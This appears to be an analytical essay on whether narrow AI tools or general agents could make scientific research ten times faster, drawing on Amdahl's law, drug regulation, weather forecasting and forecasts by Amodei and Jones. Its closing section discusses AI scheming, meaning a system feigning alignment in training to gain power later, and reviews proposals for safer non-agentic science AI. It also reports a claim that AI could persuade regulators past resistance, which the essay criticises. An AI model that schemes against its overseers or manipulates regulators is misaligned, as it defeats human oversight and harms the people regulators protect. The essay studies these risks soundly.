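| 6 | 2.5 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 10 | none | 5 |

Each tool saves a tenth of the original time, but later tools increase speed more because less time is left. The first makes the project 11 percent faster, while the ninth doubles the speed reached with eight. Small gains from the first few tools are therefore weak evidence about what a full set could do. A laboratory that can spend the saved money on the remaining steps may gain somewhat more speed than the table shows.

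Several tools together must take over at least nine tenths of the work to make research ten times faster. *Barbarians at the Gate* proposes automating two stages that take 41.6 percent of the effort in computer systems research. Tools that completed both stages instantly would speed up the work by a factor of 1.7. To reach a factor of ten, further tools would have to take over about five sixths of the remaining work.

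With the assumed handover delays, nine tools give a speedup of 3.6 instead of 10, and ten tools give only 5. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes such delays in current research, where work stalls until researchers have analysed the data, designed the next experiment or arranged equipment at another facility.

How much time AI saves depends partly on the order of the steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a process in which a person checks only the last output of a run of neighbouring AI steps. In one of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well. With hours as the unit, each takes a person 8 hours. Prompting the AI and checking its result takes 6 hours per attempt, and 70 percent of attempts succeed, so using AI for one step takes 8.6 hours on average, longer than a person needs. But if the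 two steps are neighbours, the AI can do both before anyone checks, and an attempt at the pair still takes 6 hours. Both steps succeed in 49 percent of attempts, so the pair takes 12.2 hours on average instead of 16. If a step that AI does badly comes between them, AI saves no time on either.

Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in data on occupations and business processes. AI did neighbouring steps together far more often than would happen by chance, and it did a smaller share of the work where the steps that suited it were scattered. Their data cover ordinary jobs, not research in particular, and a language model supplied part of the order of the steps. Still, the result fits drug discovery, where Insilico Medicine used AI for two neighbouring steps, choosing the target and designing the molecule, before laboratory work began.

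Chaining more tools together also lets errors build up. If nine tools are each right 95 percent of the time and fail independently, all nine are right only 63 percent of the time. That may be acceptable if a quick check at the end reveals the failure, but not if the check is a six-month animal study.

Richardson calls integration the bottleneck for AI in science. He suggests tools that handle several related narrow tasks, and software that connects them to the rest of a laboratory's work, including its robots. A fixed script can pass results from one tool to the next when the steps always come in the same order, but a person or another system has to choose the next step when a surprising result changes what it should be.

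### Predictions that replace experiments

If a tool's predictions are good enough, researchers can skip a step that the tool doesn't perform. Suppose prediction takes 10 percent of a project and the experiment that tests it takes 40 percent. Making the prediction instant speeds up the project by a factor of at most 1.11. If researchers trust the prediction enough to skip the experiment, the limit rises to 2. If they still run the experiment in a quarter of cases, the average project takes 60 percent of its original time, a speedup of 1.67.

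Drug regulators already accept predictions from two programs in place of a laboratory test in some cases. Medicines contain trace impurities left over from manufacturing, and some could cause cancer by damaging DNA. The standard laboratory check, the Ames test, exposes bacteria to the impurity and looks for mutations. Under an international guideline, a company can first run two programs that predict the result from the impurity's chemical structure. One applies rules written by experts, and the other uses statistical patterns from earlier tests. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023), the company needs no further genetic toxicity tests if both programs predict no mutations and patients take in at most 1 mg of the impurity a day.

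Regulators still want more evidence in several situations:

- If long-term patients take in more than 1 mg a day, the company should consider laboratory tests for mutations and for chromosome damage, even when both predictions are reassuring.
- If a program raises an alarm, the company can run the Ames test or keep the impurity below a very low limit, typically 1.5 micrograms a day for lifelong treatment.
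- If the chemical is too unlike those a program was built for, the case needs further assessment, such as a review by an expert.

When the Ames test and the prediction disagree, the test result counts.

The replacement works because the question is narrow. Chemists understand well which structures react with DNA, developers can train their programs on the results of one standard test, and the dose limit reduces the harm from a wrong answer. AlphaFold did not reduce the number of experiments to a comparable degree, partly because biologists wanted to know more about a protein than its default shape.

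Replacing longer studies saves more time but requires more evidence. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reports that the US regulator has ended unnecessary six-month primate studies for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of protein drugs. It also lets some companies replace cancer studies that need over 1,000 animals with an assessment of all the existing evidence. That evidence is of many kinds, so only part of the time saved is due to AI. The agency's draft guidance still gives examples of cases that may need animal studies of three months or longer, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

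Sertkaya and colleagues estimated that the path from discovery to approval takes 117 months. Removing a six-month study would speed it up by a factor of at most 1.05, while a prediction that could replace the Phase III trial would speed it up by a factor of 1.28. But regulators would have to compare that prediction with the results of many completed trials before they could trust it.

### Gustafson's reply to Amdahl

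Even when no single project gets much faster, researchers can use the time they save to do more projects. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) makes a similar point about computers. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was sequential, which by Amdahl's formula limits the speedup on a fixed problem to between about 110 and 200. The group instead made the problems much larger, which hardly increased the sequential part, and reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson argued that people with a faster computer usually choose a finer grid or more time steps and wait about as long as before.

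*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that the two formulas are consistent but measure the sequential share differently. Suppose a run on ten processors spends 60 percent of its time on sequential work and 40 percent on parallel work. A single processor would need 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6 times as long, so the speedup is 4.6. On that single processor, the sequential work would take 13 percent of the time, and Amdahl's formula with 13 percent also gives 4.6. Using 60 percent in Amdahl's formula would wrongly give 1.6.

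*Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) also distinguishes doing more work from solving a proportionally larger problem. Halving both the grid spacing and the time step of a three-dimensional simulation takes 16 times as much computing. A computer that does 1,000 times the work can therefore make the simulation only about 5.6 times finer.

The same reasoning applies to a laboratory where each project needs six months of a scientist's desk work, followed by an 18-month animal study that technicians run. The scientist can finish two projects a year, with three studies under way at any time. If a tool cuts the desk work to one month, each project takes 19 months instead of 24, a speedup of 1.26. But the scientist can finish 12 projects a year, six times as many, if the animal facility can run 18 studies at once. Hebenstreit and colleagues ask researchers to report speed and throughput separately,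 because a figure such as "six times" could refer to either.

Higher throughput can bring an answer sooner when the projects are independent attempts at the same goal. Suppose each drug takes 18 months to test and has a one in ten chance of working. A lab that tests one drug at a time needs 15 years on average to find one that works. If it tests 30 at once, it has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one within 18 months, even though each test takes as long as before.

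Parallel projects help much less when each question depends on the previous answer. Chemists could not design drugs against imatinib-resistant leukaemia until they knew which mutations caused the resistance. Five such questions in a row, each needing an 18-month experiment, take seven and a half years no matter how many laboratories work on them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* concludes that AI will help people solve more routine problems but will not speed up exploration at the frontier, where each insight depends on earlier ones. That conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, including that people must make every novel decision.

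Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting for an experiment's result by running every possible follow-up at the same time. If the experiment has two possible results, running it alongside both follow-ups takes three experiments instead of two, but half the time. Doing the same for five successive questions would take 31 experiments instead of five. This is more practical when experiments take little work to design, but the researchers must know the possible answers in advance.

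### Weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, the prediction is close to the finished product. According to Pinnington (2026), a scientist at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), forecasters usually collect observations, combine them into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, run a physics-based model, then process and distribute the results. An AI model can replace the physics-based one.

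ECMWF began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in February 2025. According to ECMWF (2025), the AI system produces a 15-day forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy the physics model does. Its greater benefit is accuracy. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics model's for most variables. For rain and snow, this gives up to a day of extra warning. However, the AI system uses a coarser grid (31 km instead of 9 km) and tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones. ECMWF still considers the physics model indispensable for fine detail.

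The gains are even clearer for hurricane paths. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that up to early September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted this year's storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model. Five days ahead, its errors were up to 30 percent smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) describes how, in October, the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed to Louisiana. DeepMind's model did less well on the storm's strength. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

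Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told Meszaros that AI developers now make ten years' worth of progress in one, which would be a transformative speedup from a narrow tool. The Hurricane Center's director says errors in predicted storm strength have roughly halved since Hurricane Katrina, 21 years ago. If track errors had fallen at the same pace, a 30 percent cut would have taken about 11 years. The center's forecasters have used the DeepMind model for two seasons, which suggests a rough speedup of five or six times, rather than ten, at the range where the model does best.

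Few fields have conditions as favourable as weather forecasting. Weather services had already collected decades of data, and each day's weather tests the previous forecasts at no extra cost. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) likewise treats fields where the whole research cycle can run on a computer as a special case. In other fields, it predicts that choosing problems, obtaining physical evidence and validating results will become the main constraints.

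The goal also matters. If the goal is to protect people from hurricanes, a forecast is only one step. The Hurricane Center's staff still combine several models, smooth out sudden jumps between updates and turn the result into warnings about specific hazards. Officials then have to order evacuations, and people have to be able to leave.

### What happened after computers and DNA sequencing

Decades of experience with earlier research tools offer a test of this limit. Jones uses matrix inversion in economics as an example of a vast speedup in one task that did little for the whole field. But before computers, economists avoided matrices that would have taken a lifetime to invert by hand. They worked with smaller data sets, so calculation took up far less of a typical project than the example suggests. If it took 10 percent of their time, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of at most 1.11. Economists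 then used their computers for larger studies, much as Gustafson would have expected. Some of the benefit may therefore be better answers instead of faster ones, and nobody has a good measure of progress in economics that includes both.

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) argues that earlier information technology sped up data collection and analysis without changing how scientists draw conclusions. It finds that research using both AI and supercomputers is more often highly novel and highly influential. That may partly reflect who has access to them, since the paper also reports that supercomputers and AI expertise are concentrated in a few countries, elite institutions and private firms.

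DNA sequencing is a more hopeful precedent. The Human Genome Project took 13 years, until 2003, to read the three billion letters of human DNA. Sequencing is now routine, and researchers use it to compare tumours, follow a virus as it mutates and study extinct populations from old bones. Besides speeding up existing projects in these areas, cheap sequencing made many new ones possible, which Amdahl's formula leaves out. For a fixed goal such as new drugs per research dollar, the record is much less impressive, as Eroom's law shows.

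Cheap sequencing also made AlphaFold possible, because it let biologists collect the many related sequences that AlphaFold needs. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes AlphaMissense, which builds on AlphaFold to predict whether a change to one amino acid causes disease. In Kohli's view, reading DNA is no longer enough, because researchers also need to know what each change does. Each tool in this series helped to remove an obstacle that the previous one had left, and none had to plan a research project. But people chose each new problem, and the series took decades.

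### Aiming at problems that hold up many others

Kohli argues for aiming AI at "root node" problems such as protein folding. His team at Google DeepMind also looks for problems that scientists agree traditional methods will not solve within ten years. He reports that more than three million scientists in 190 countries have used the AlphaFold database. If it saved each of them one week, it saved almost 58,000 years of work in total, but hardly any project would have finished much sooner.

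A root node tool can therefore do a great deal of good even if it can only speed up each project a little. The benefit is largest where many projects are waiting for the same answer. It can be hard to judge beforehand where that is the case, as AlphaFold suggests, since early drug research showed no clear shift after it.

The benefit of a narrow tool is easy to overestimate. Kohli writes that GNoME, his other main example, delivered the equivalent of 800 years of scientific progress in a day, but that can be true only of predicting stable crystals, not of making and testing them.

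The problems that hold up the most research may also lack the data that AI needs. Models that predict protein structure had decades of experimental structures to learn from. In drug development, the equivalent problem is predicting whether targeting a particular protein will help patients. A model would have to learn this largely from completed clinical trials, which are slow, expensive and few for most proteins.

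## Whether a tenfold speedup requires broadly capable agents

Narrow tools leave people with physical experiments and with thinking for which good training data are scarce, such as deciding which protein to target. Broadly capable agents could take over most of the thinking, and they might also reduce the number of experiments. The argument that a transformative speedup depends on them has four parts:

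1. The steps that narrow tools leave alone take most of a project's time.
2. No practical set of narrow tools could cover enough of those steps.
3. A broadly capable agent could cover them.
4. A tenfold speedup therefore needs such agents.

### Two invented fields

The table shows how many days of a 100-day project go to each kind of work in two invented fields, and the resulting ceilings on speedup.

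| | Laboratory field | Field of pure thought |
|---|---|---|
| Step that a narrow tool performs | 10 days | 50 days |
| Other thinking and coordination | 40 days | 45 days |
| Physical work | 50 days | 5 days |
| Ceiling with the tool | 1.11 | 2 |
| Ceiling with an agent that does all the thinking | 2 | 20 |

The argument for agents is strong only where the work left by the narrow tool is thinking. In the field of pure thought, almost all of it is, so an agent raises the maximum speedup tenfold. In the laboratory field, an agent less than doubles the maximum, because the experiments still take 50 days. A tenfold speedup there would require the physical work to take ten days or less, however capable the agent is.

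These ceilings assume that the agent's thinking takes no time. An agent that thought ten times faster than people would speed up the laboratory field by a factor of 1.8 and the field of pure thought by 6.9. It would have to think 19 times faster than people to speed up the field of pure thought tenfold.

The agent would also have to do nearly all of the thinking. If it left people with half of the 45 days, the ceiling in the field of pure thought would fall from 20 to 3.6. TsviBT (2026) raises this possibility for biology in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* TsviBT supposes that AI keeps roughly its present mix of abilities, and suggests that it might then speed up some tasks a hundredfold but help only a little with designing new kinds of experiment or forming new concepts.

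### How much of the work the tools leave

In most laboratory research, narrow tools leave most of the work undone. In drug development, for example, everything before human trials is only about a quarter of the path to approval.

A tenfold speedup does not require broadly capable agents when the goal is close to what a narrow tool produces. A forecast of a hurricane's path needs few further steps, and a certified proof settles whether a conjecture is true. Whether narrow tools leave most of the work undone depends on the goal as much as on the field.

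### Researchers directing many tools

Narrow tools do not have to cover every step of research, because people can do the rest, such as choosing the question, deciding which tool to run next and judging the results. Farming went through a long stage in which machines did some of the work and people did the rest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that even when machines do 90 percent of a job, people can do ten times more of the remaining 10 percent and so produce ten times as much.

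Researchers could in principle achieve a tenfold gain in throughput in the same way, without any agent. Each scientist would run ten times as many projects, which would require tools that do nine tenths of the scientist's work on each project, and ten times as many instruments, animals and patients. A single project would speed up much less.

Suppose good tools let people do the "other thinking" in the two invented fields four times faster. The next table shows the result, and also what happens if better methods cut the physical work to a fifth.

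| | Laboratory field | Field of pure thought |
|---|---|---|
| People with many narrow tools | 1.67 | 6.2 |
| The same, with physical work cut to a fifth | 5 | 8.2 |
| Agent, with physical work cut to a fifth | 10 | 100 |

In the laboratory field, people with good tools get most of the way to the agent's maximum speedup of 2x. Once they have those tools, reducing the physical work helps them far more than replacing them with an agent would. In the field of pure thought, people are the bottleneck, and the agent's maximum speedup of 20x is more than three times what people with good tools can reach.

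The assumption that scientists think four times faster is generous. Among the scientists surveyed in 2026, those who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week, and they had general models as well as narrow tools.

Human decisions also take up a larger share of a project's time when its experiments are shorter. Consider a hypothetical project with 20 rounds of experiments, in which each result determines the next experiment. If an experiment takes a week and people need two days to interpret it and plan the next, the project takes 180 days. An agent that needed an hour per decision would cut this to 141 days, a speedup of 1.3. If each experiment takes only a day, the agent cuts the project from 60 days to 21, a speedup of 2.9. A laboratory with fast robots therefore has much more reason to let an agent make these decisions than one that runs slow experiments on mice.

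The best reason to doubt that narrow tools will cover enough steps is that someone has to build a separate tool for each gap, whereas the developers of a general model can fill many gaps at once. Amodei describes how companies find out what a model does badly, collect examples of those tasks and train the next model on them. For instance, image generators used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, but developers soon fixed this.

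That method works best when developers can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, so it helps much less with choosing research problems. A general model can also do single steps under a person's direction, so there is better support for needing broad abilities than for needing an agent that runs the whole project.

### Slow experiments limit agents too

Even if an agent did all the thinking in a laboratory project, it would still have to wait for cells to grow, patients to respond and regulators to decide. This is the strongest objection to the claim that agents could cover the remaining steps. Jones expects superintelligent AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but he thinks progress may speed up only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

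Other writers consider institutions a bigger obstacle than biology. In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that regulation and laborious clinical trials will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI, and that spending billions on faster laboratory research will not change this. She compares the problem to housing, which has become more expensive despite decades of better building technology.

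Teslo writes that someone at an AI laboratory told her AI would soon be persuasive enough to overcome political resistance. This is a poor answer even if the prediction is right. Patients rely on regulators to respond to evidence about a drug, and a regulator who gave way to a persuasive program would no longer protect them.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known forecast of a tenfold speedup in a laboratory science is Amodei's in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He predicted that "powerful AI" could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. He uses the term for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work on its own for days or weeks, direct people and control laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He stresses that he has in mind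 a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has them run by robots or people, and invents new methods, rather than a tool for analysing data.

Amodei accepts that cells and animals have a fixed speed and that many experiments have to follow one another, so he doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year. He argues that better methods could make ten years enough. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include cheap DNA sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks that if there were many more talented researchers, they could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

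He points out that a few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the successful projects were small and had little support. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI system could pursue them at the same time.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. The same people may succeed repeatedly because they have the best laboratories, and people remember the neglected projects that worked and forget the ones that failed. Amodei also says that biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. In the 1980s, they had noticed a pattern of repeated DNA. An experiment first showed in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, so biologists spent at least part of the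 25 years gathering evidence.

Amodei's forecast of ten times as much progress also requires the rest of biology to speed up along with the major discoveries, and he does say that everything else mostly follows from them. Suppose instead that major discoveries become ten times as frequent, but they drive half of the progress and the other half continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If biologists need both, as in Amdahl's formula, it becomes only 1.8 times as fast.

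In medicine, the rest of the work includes clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect a benefit. This has some merit, because doubling the size of a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. He cites the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and considers about a year per drug compatible with his forecast. That would be almost ten times as fast as the 117 months that Sertkaya and colleagues estimated for the path from discovery to approval.

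The Covid vaccines are an unusually favourable example, because infections were so common that the trials could measure protection within months. Imatinib may be a better guide. Even with very clear results and a record-fast review, it took 35 months to get from its first trial to approval, about two and a half times as fast as the average of 86 months. For slow diseases such as Alzheimer's, even an excellent drug needs a long trial unless doctors can find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

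### Where Amodei and Jones disagree

Jones quotes Amodei's essay at the start of his paper and applies his model to the millions of AI geniuses the essay describes. If θ is −1 and AI can do at most half of the tasks that human researchers do now, no amount of AI intelligence produces a tenfold speedup. Amodei would probably accept this calculation, but his AI geniuses also direct experiments and change which ones are necessary, whereas Jones's model assumes a fixed list of research tasks.

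In the hypothetical laboratory field, the disagreement is about whether the physical work still takes about 50 days or falls to ten. Evidence from existing tools favours Jones so far. Drug regulators accept predictions in place of laboratory tests only in limited cases, and biologists kept determining protein structures by experiment after AlphaFold. But these tools were narrow, and Amodei's claim is about systems that could invent new instruments as important as the microscope.

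New instruments would help. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, explains that biologists want to measure cells quickly, without killing them, and across many variables at once, but that each existing tool can do only two of these. The best current method for studying a white blood cell as it hunts bacteria kills the cell and measures 20,000 variables only once. This supports Amodei's view of where the largest gains are. It also means an agent would have to wait while people or robots built and tested the instruments it had designed.

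Amodei has kept his forecast but now puts more weight on institutions. In January 2026 he repeated his forecast of a century of progress in a decade, but added in a footnote that many effects of powerful AI might come a few years after the technology. In June he warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and that AI would "jam or overload" the system without reform. This brings him closer to his critics. An economics blogger who replied to his original essay in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agreed with much of it but expected slower progress, because human failings, laws and institutions seemed more binding to the blogger than to Amodei.

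In November 2026 Amodei said that, with AI, four diseases could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* reports that he made the forecast in a video for investors before Anthropic's public share offering. The 2024 essay had discussed cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, with a different goal for each. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports doubts that such predictions are realistic. Agrawal and colleagues advise discounting forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who may sincerely be too optimistic and whose optimism also helps them raise money.

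Jones seems not to have changed his view. He used the same model in his 2026 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

Some of the changes Amodei wants do not need a virtual biologist. His June essay lists trial steps that AI might soon replace or shorten, such as testing toxicity in several animal species, finding the right dose and recruiting patients for a comparison group. Replacing or shortening each step requires a well-defined prediction, which a narrow tool could supply if it had the data. Agents have a stronger advantage in inventing new methods.

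### From specialised models to agents that call them

In 2026, AI companies increasingly offered scientists general agents that can use specialised models as tools. Co-Scientist, for example, uses AlphaFold. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes agents built on Claude that work on the analysis, annotation and coordination between discoveries, which can stretch a project over years. In the invented laboratory field, this work is part of the 40 days of other thinking and coordination.

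General models have also taken on work that used to need a specialist. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that two versions of Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Each target used to take a specialist weeks or months. Between 22 and 35 percent of the designs bound, so testing about ten designs for a typical target would usually yield at least one that binds.

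John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. His move fits the same pattern, though one person's change of job is weak evidence for it.

These examples show that general agents can now perform or direct steps that once needed separate tools and experts. The agents call narrow tools, so the examples do not show that such tools are obsolete. They also provide little evidence about overall speed, because designing a binder is only an early step towards a drug. The companies sell general agents, which gives them a commercial reason to present these agents as the future of science.

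Anthropic has some of the strongest general models in the world but still found that it needed a place to run experiments, which gives some idea of what agents cannot yet do alone. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes the company's partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, and its own search for drugs against rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), the company has also set up a biology laboratory and gone beyond evaluation on computers.

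### Smaller speedups that would still matter

The tenfold threshold comes from economic history. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the research and grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Industrial Revolution made economic growth roughly 10 to 20 times faster than before 1700, so Jones set the threshold at ten.

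He considers a 1.2-fold or 1.5-fold speedup far more feasible. He calls AI that achieves it "economically meaningful" because even gains of this size would make people much richer in the long run. Agrawal and colleagues use a lower threshold for the word "transformational", which they would apply to a rise in economic growth from 2 to 4 percent a year. That rise would double incomes every 18 years instead of every 35.

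The case for agents is much weaker at these lower thresholds. In the hypothetical laboratory field, people with many narrow tools speed up research 1.67 times without any change to the experiments, and 2 times if the physical work also becomes a quarter faster. An agent could match the twofold speedup by speeding up only the thinking, but it would no longer be the only way to achieve it.

### Bottlenecks between industries

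Speeding up the whole economy tenfold would be harder than speeding up one field of research tenfold. Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks limit each field's progress and the slowest industries limit the economy, because people need what every industry produces.

Suppose people want one unit of medicine for every unit of nursing care, and each takes an hour of work. If new technology makes medicine ten times faster to produce, one unit of each takes 1.1 hours instead of 2. The economy can then supply 1.8 times as much of both, provided workers move from medicine to nursing. Even if medicine took no work at all, the supply would only double. A tenfold gain would require nursing to become much more productive too.

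The economist Charles Jones (not Benjamin Jones) has become more cautious for a related reason. In 2024 he examined the implications of growth of perhaps 10 percent a year if AI could innovate by itself. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he has since calculated that automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the US economy, would raise output by only 50 percent. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when one third of the work is accelerated.

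Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, modeled the US economy as machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. The tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the rest. In their simulation, output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration in automation, and 19 percent higher in 2060. Over the first 20 years, the gain is equivalent to about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Growth eventually reaches at least 5 percent a year in every scenario they tried.

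They call these numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past. The simulation also relies on historical rates of automation. Amodei notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If AI takes over other tasks at a similar pace, the estimates for 2040 will be much too low. The model's logic would still hold, because output would depend on the tasks AI had not yet automated.

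Faster research may also fail to raise growth because new ideas spread slowly. The share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. Many economists conclude that ideas have become harder to find. If they are right, millions of AI researchers would address the problem directly. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by EIG, an economic policy group in Washington, describes a study that suggests a different explanation. Teresa Fort and colleagues examined more than four decades of company data and found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and still turn them into growth about as well. Something else has slowed growth at all firms, whether or not they innovate. EIG suggests that ideas now spread more slowly from leading companies to the rest, that the workforce is growing more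 slowly, and that large companies use political connections to keep out competitors. Neither narrow tools nor agents would remove these obstacles simply by producing more discoveries.

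## Narrow tools as a safer route to scientific progress

If narrow tools could deliver most of the scientific benefit of AI, people would lose little by holding back broadly capable agents until they knew how to control them. If agents could deliver far more, people would lose much more by waiting, and fewer companies and governments would agree to it. Replacing people who have good tools with an agent would add little speed in the invented laboratory field, but would more than triple the maximum speedup in the invented field of pure thought. Relying on tools would therefore sacrifice much less progress in laboratory science than in mathematics or software.

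### What a system needs in order to scheme

The main danger that narrow tools might avoid is scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its overseers' aims so it can pursue different ones later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines the term more narrowly, as performing well in training because the system expects this to help it, or other AI systems, gain power afterwards.

Carlsmith lists three requirements for scheming. The system must understand that it is an AI in training and roughly how the training works. It must also have goals that reach beyond the "episode", the period over which training rewards its results. If developers score each answer separately, for example, the episode ends with the answer, and a schemer would care about what happens afterward. Finally, the system must seek good scores as a way to gain power, perhaps because it expects good scores to protect its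 goals from further training. To deceive its overseers, it would also need some idea of what they believe and what would make them suspicious. Carlsmith does not list this separately, but a system could hardly pass tests of its motives without it.

Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a somewhat better-than-human model that has goals, understands its situation and has been trained by ordinary methods on varied, lengthy real-world tasks. An agent trained to run research projects would fit that description well, because projects last for months. Carlsmith thinks shorter training tasks might reduce the risk. He also sees some reasons for hope, since training might keep changing a schemer's goals despite its pretence, which would defeat the purpose of pretending, and the extra reasoning that scheming requires might lower the model's scores.

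AlphaFold meets none of these requirements. Its developers trained it to match known structures, so its training did not depend on the later effects of its predictions. Its input contains nothing about the people who use it, so it cannot detect that a biologist is about to test its answer. Its predictions can be wrong, and a malicious user could misuse a correct one, but it has no plan to mislead anyone.

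Provers are a less clear case. AlphaProof does pursue a goal, but the goal is met once Lean accepts a proof, and it involves nothing outside mathematics. The general models that outperformed it on research problems learned from vast amounts of text, including text about people, AI training and safety tests. When such a model only writes proofs, Lean still rejects any false ones, so mathematicians can use the results safely. But the model still has much of the knowledge that scheming requires, even when its job is narrow.

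### Proposals for science without agents

Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, made the most ambitious claim for narrow systems. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform some task. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides from a workshop that January, calls research and development "a bunch of tasks to automate". Building new AI services is one of those tasks, so on his view the collection could in time do everything a general agent could, at a superhuman level, and people would lose no science by doing without general agents.

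Drexler's model has a weak point in research, where a person or a service has to choose the next step after a surprising result. People may become the bottleneck if they make that choice, but if a planning service makes it, the collection of services starts to resemble an agent. Drexler accepts that researchers need to learn more about preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging, and that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

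Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers limiting what a system knows about. Developers would train "STEM AI" only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it considered nothing else. A system without a detailed model of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people. Hubinger thinks the benefits could be huge, including cures for major diseases, and could exceed those of any other form of advanced AI. But he warns that the restriction could rule out many uses. It would exclude most of economics and psychology, for example, because they study people.

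The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have broad knowledge but no goals, and could act only by answering questions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), they argue, drawing partly on the work of the physicist Max Tegmark, that a system endangers human control only if it combines intelligence, ways of acting in the world, and goals. One part of the Scientist AI would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

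Researchers could use the same probabilities to choose experiments. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. In one experiment, a positive result has a 90 percent chance under one theory and a 10 percent chance under the other. On average, the result provides 0.53 of the one bit of information needed to settle which theory is true. A second experiment, with chances of 60 and 40 percent, would provide only 0.03 bits. Scientist AI could make this calculation without preferring either theory. It would suggest the more informative experiment, and people would run it.

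Bengio and colleagues expect this to speed up science dramatically but give no figure. The limits on laboratory work would still apply. The proposal is also largely untested, and by 2025 the methods for generating theories had worked only on specialised problems with short theories.

LawZero, a non-profit where Bengio directs the research, has since published a mathematical safety argument. Its central condition, described in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), is that training must never reward the system for what its answers cause people to do. Under stated assumptions, a system that meets this condition is extremely unlikely to become dangerous through hidden goals. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the system, and LawZero is itself working on such agents.

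The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, would allow a wider range of systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he opposes AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He calls the rest "tool AI" and wants more safeguards for systems that combine two of these properties. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he predicts that tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants", because millions of scientists could use them. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

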